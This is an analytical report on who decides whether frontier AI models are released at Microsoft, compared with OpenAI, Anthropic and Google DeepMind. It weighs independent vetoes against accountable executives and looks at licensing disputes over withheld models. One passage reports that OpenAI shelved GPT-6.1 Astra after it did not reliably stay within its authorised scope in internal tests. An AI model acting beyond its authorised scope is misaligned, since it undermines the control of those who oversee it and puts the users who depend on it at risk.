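The reporting lines among the people building Microsoft's AI are fairly clear. Suleyman reports to Nadella. Ali Farhadi, former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, joined Microsoft as a corporate vice president under Suleyman, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that by August Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team, whose long-term mission he described as self-sufficiency.

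In the memo that Windows Central quotes, Nadella made Suleyman responsible both for advancing "the frontiers of model science" and for keeping human control central to that work. This combination helps because the people who design a model can often fix a safety problem with less work than anyone who finds it later. But the person responsible for delivering a model on time should not also make the final decision on whether it is safe enough.

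Much less is known about the people who might refuse a release. Microsoft does not state in the framework who writes the recommendation to deploy, who Crampton reports to, or whether she can take a dispute directly to the board. In 2023, the company described its AI Red Team as independent of the groups that build models and products. That independence protects the team's findings from interference, but the team does not decide how Microsoft acts on them.

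Nadella is the only executive with authority over everyone involved, and he could stop a release through his ordinary powers as chief executive. It is less clear whether he could approve a model that the officers had refused. The framework calls their decision final, but they would have to uphold it against their own boss.

The reorganisation left one partial check, which is that Andreou's Copilot team could in principle decline an MAI model it did not trust. Andreou does not report to Suleyman, and Copilot relies heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. The team would probably weigh price and quality as well as safety, though, and Nadella wants Microsoft's own models to lower its costs. The Decoder also points out that depending on outside suppliers is a business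 risk for Microsoft. Refusing an MAI model would therefore go against the company's strategy, and Microsoft could still sell the model to other customers.

### Decision-makers at other developers

The table compares the published arrangements at four companies. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy shown here, so some details may have changed.

| Company | Who decides | Main check on the decision |
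|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and board oversight, with no stated procedure for reversing a decision |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead |
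| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body that reviews the safety case | The review itself, inside the company |

OpenAI has the strongest formal check, because a committee of directors can overrule the executives. The directors of OpenAI Ireland, its provider in the EU, oversee serious risks there. OpenAI presents material changes to its framework to both groups of directors.

Anthropic's policy relied more on accountable executives. It gave the decision to two identifiable people, one of whom had the job of making sure the company followed the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects part of Anthropic's board, and its members have no financial stake in the company. The policy required the executives to share their decision with the Trust but did not require them to obtain its consent.

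Microsoft's arrangement is closest to Google's, since both rely on internal review. Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft has no named body that can overrule a release decision, and unlike Anthropic, it does not name the people who make that decision.

### An independent veto or accountable executives

The argument for an independent veto is that someone with no stake in a launch can weigh the effects of a delay against the risk of harm more evenly than Microsoft's executives can. The executives answer for revenue, costs and the company's competitive position, so a delay affects them immediately, while the harm from a dangerous release may be uncertain, come later and fall mostly on other people.

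A second reviewer with a veto can also catch mistakes, and the veto is much more useful when the reviewer can order new tests. Suppose a company's executives notice 70 percent of serious problems before release. If the second reviewer orders new tests and catches 70 percent of the problems the executives missed, the share that gets through falls from 30 percent to 9 percent. If the reviewer relies on the same documents as the executives and catches 20 percent of what they missed, the share falls only to 24 percent.

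Vetoes also have drawbacks. If two reviewers each wrongly block 10 percent of safe models and their errors are independent, together they block 19 percent. Some of those models might have helped doctors or people defending computer networks. An outside committee may also understand a model less well than its developers, and executives may take less care if they expect someone else to catch their errors.

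OpenAI's directors used their power to fire Altman in 2023, but they failed to win over the executives and employees, and he soon returned. The directors had also received inaccurate information about what the joint safety committee had approved. An independent body needs its own access to the facts and enough support to keep a determined management from outlasting its decisions.

Those who favour leaving release decisions to accountable executives can point to releases that companies have held back themselves. OpenAI slowed and restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Press accounts generally attribute these decisions to the companies,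 not to an independent veto. The decisions suggest that executives will accept a commercial cost when the danger is clear enough.

This evidence has two limits. The public learns about models companies hold back, but seldom about models executives released over an objection. OpenAI's executives also knew the committee could overrule them, which may have influenced their decisions even if the committee never formally stepped in.

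Microsoft's own record provides less evidence. Microsoft limited MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to approved customers, which shows that it can restrict a model before release. It does not appear to have reported delaying or stopping an MAI model under the framework. The India test suggests weaker control over releases, but it happened before the framework existed and involved OpenAI's model.

The case for an independent veto is stronger for models that Microsoft rates as high or critical risk before adding protections. A mistake with one of these models could be very harmful, and there should be few enough of them for a second review to be manageable. For ordinary models, approval by accountable executives is probably sufficient, and it is faster. But executives are accountable only if outsiders can identify them and see their reasons. Because Microsoft does not name its officers, it loses much of the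 benefit of leaving these decisions to executives.

### If OpenAI withholds a model that Microsoft can license

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra raises the opposite problem. OpenAI could decide that a finished model is too dangerous to release, while Microsoft might still want to offer it to customers. Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the companies have not said whether it covers a model once OpenAI finishes training it or only once OpenAI releases it.

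The October 2025 terms make this harder to answer because they gave Microsoft more limited rights to OpenAI's internal models. OpenAI meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so Microsoft could argue that the main licence covered the model. OpenAI could reply that cancelling the release made the model internal. The April 2026 announcement does not settle the matter.

Microsoft would also need the weights from OpenAI. The public terms do not specify when OpenAI must deliver them or whether it can refuse for safety reasons. Azure's priority as the first place OpenAI launches new products would not help Microsoft much, because OpenAI would not be launching this one.

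The Safety and Security Committee could halt OpenAI's own release. Whether it could also stop OpenAI from giving the model to a licensee depends on terms the companies have not published. OpenAI promises in its framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but does not explain whether giving Microsoft the weights would count as deployment. The understandings with the attorneys general concern OpenAI and do not clearly prevent Microsoft from using a copy it already has.

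In 2023, the joint Deployment Safety Board would have been the obvious place to settle such a dispute. Without it, the next safeguard would be Microsoft's own review. Microsoft's framework does not clearly cover an unmodified model from another company, so the Executive Officers might not have to approve the deployment, though the general programme would still apply. If Microsoft fine-tuned the model heavily enough, it would have to screen the new version, and the decision could then reach the officers.

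A public launch against OpenAI's wishes seems unlikely. Microsoft would risk a lawsuit and severe damage to its reputation, and it would undermine a company in which it has a large stake. Internal use or a small trial seems more plausible, because it would attract less attention and the staff involved might see it as ordinary testing. The India test was a deployment of that kind.

The public terms do not show who could deploy a model that OpenAI has withheld. In practice, OpenAI could probably prevent Microsoft from deploying it by not sharing the weights. If Microsoft already had the weights, the outcome would depend on the unpublished contract and on whether Microsoft's executives chose to respect OpenAI's decision.
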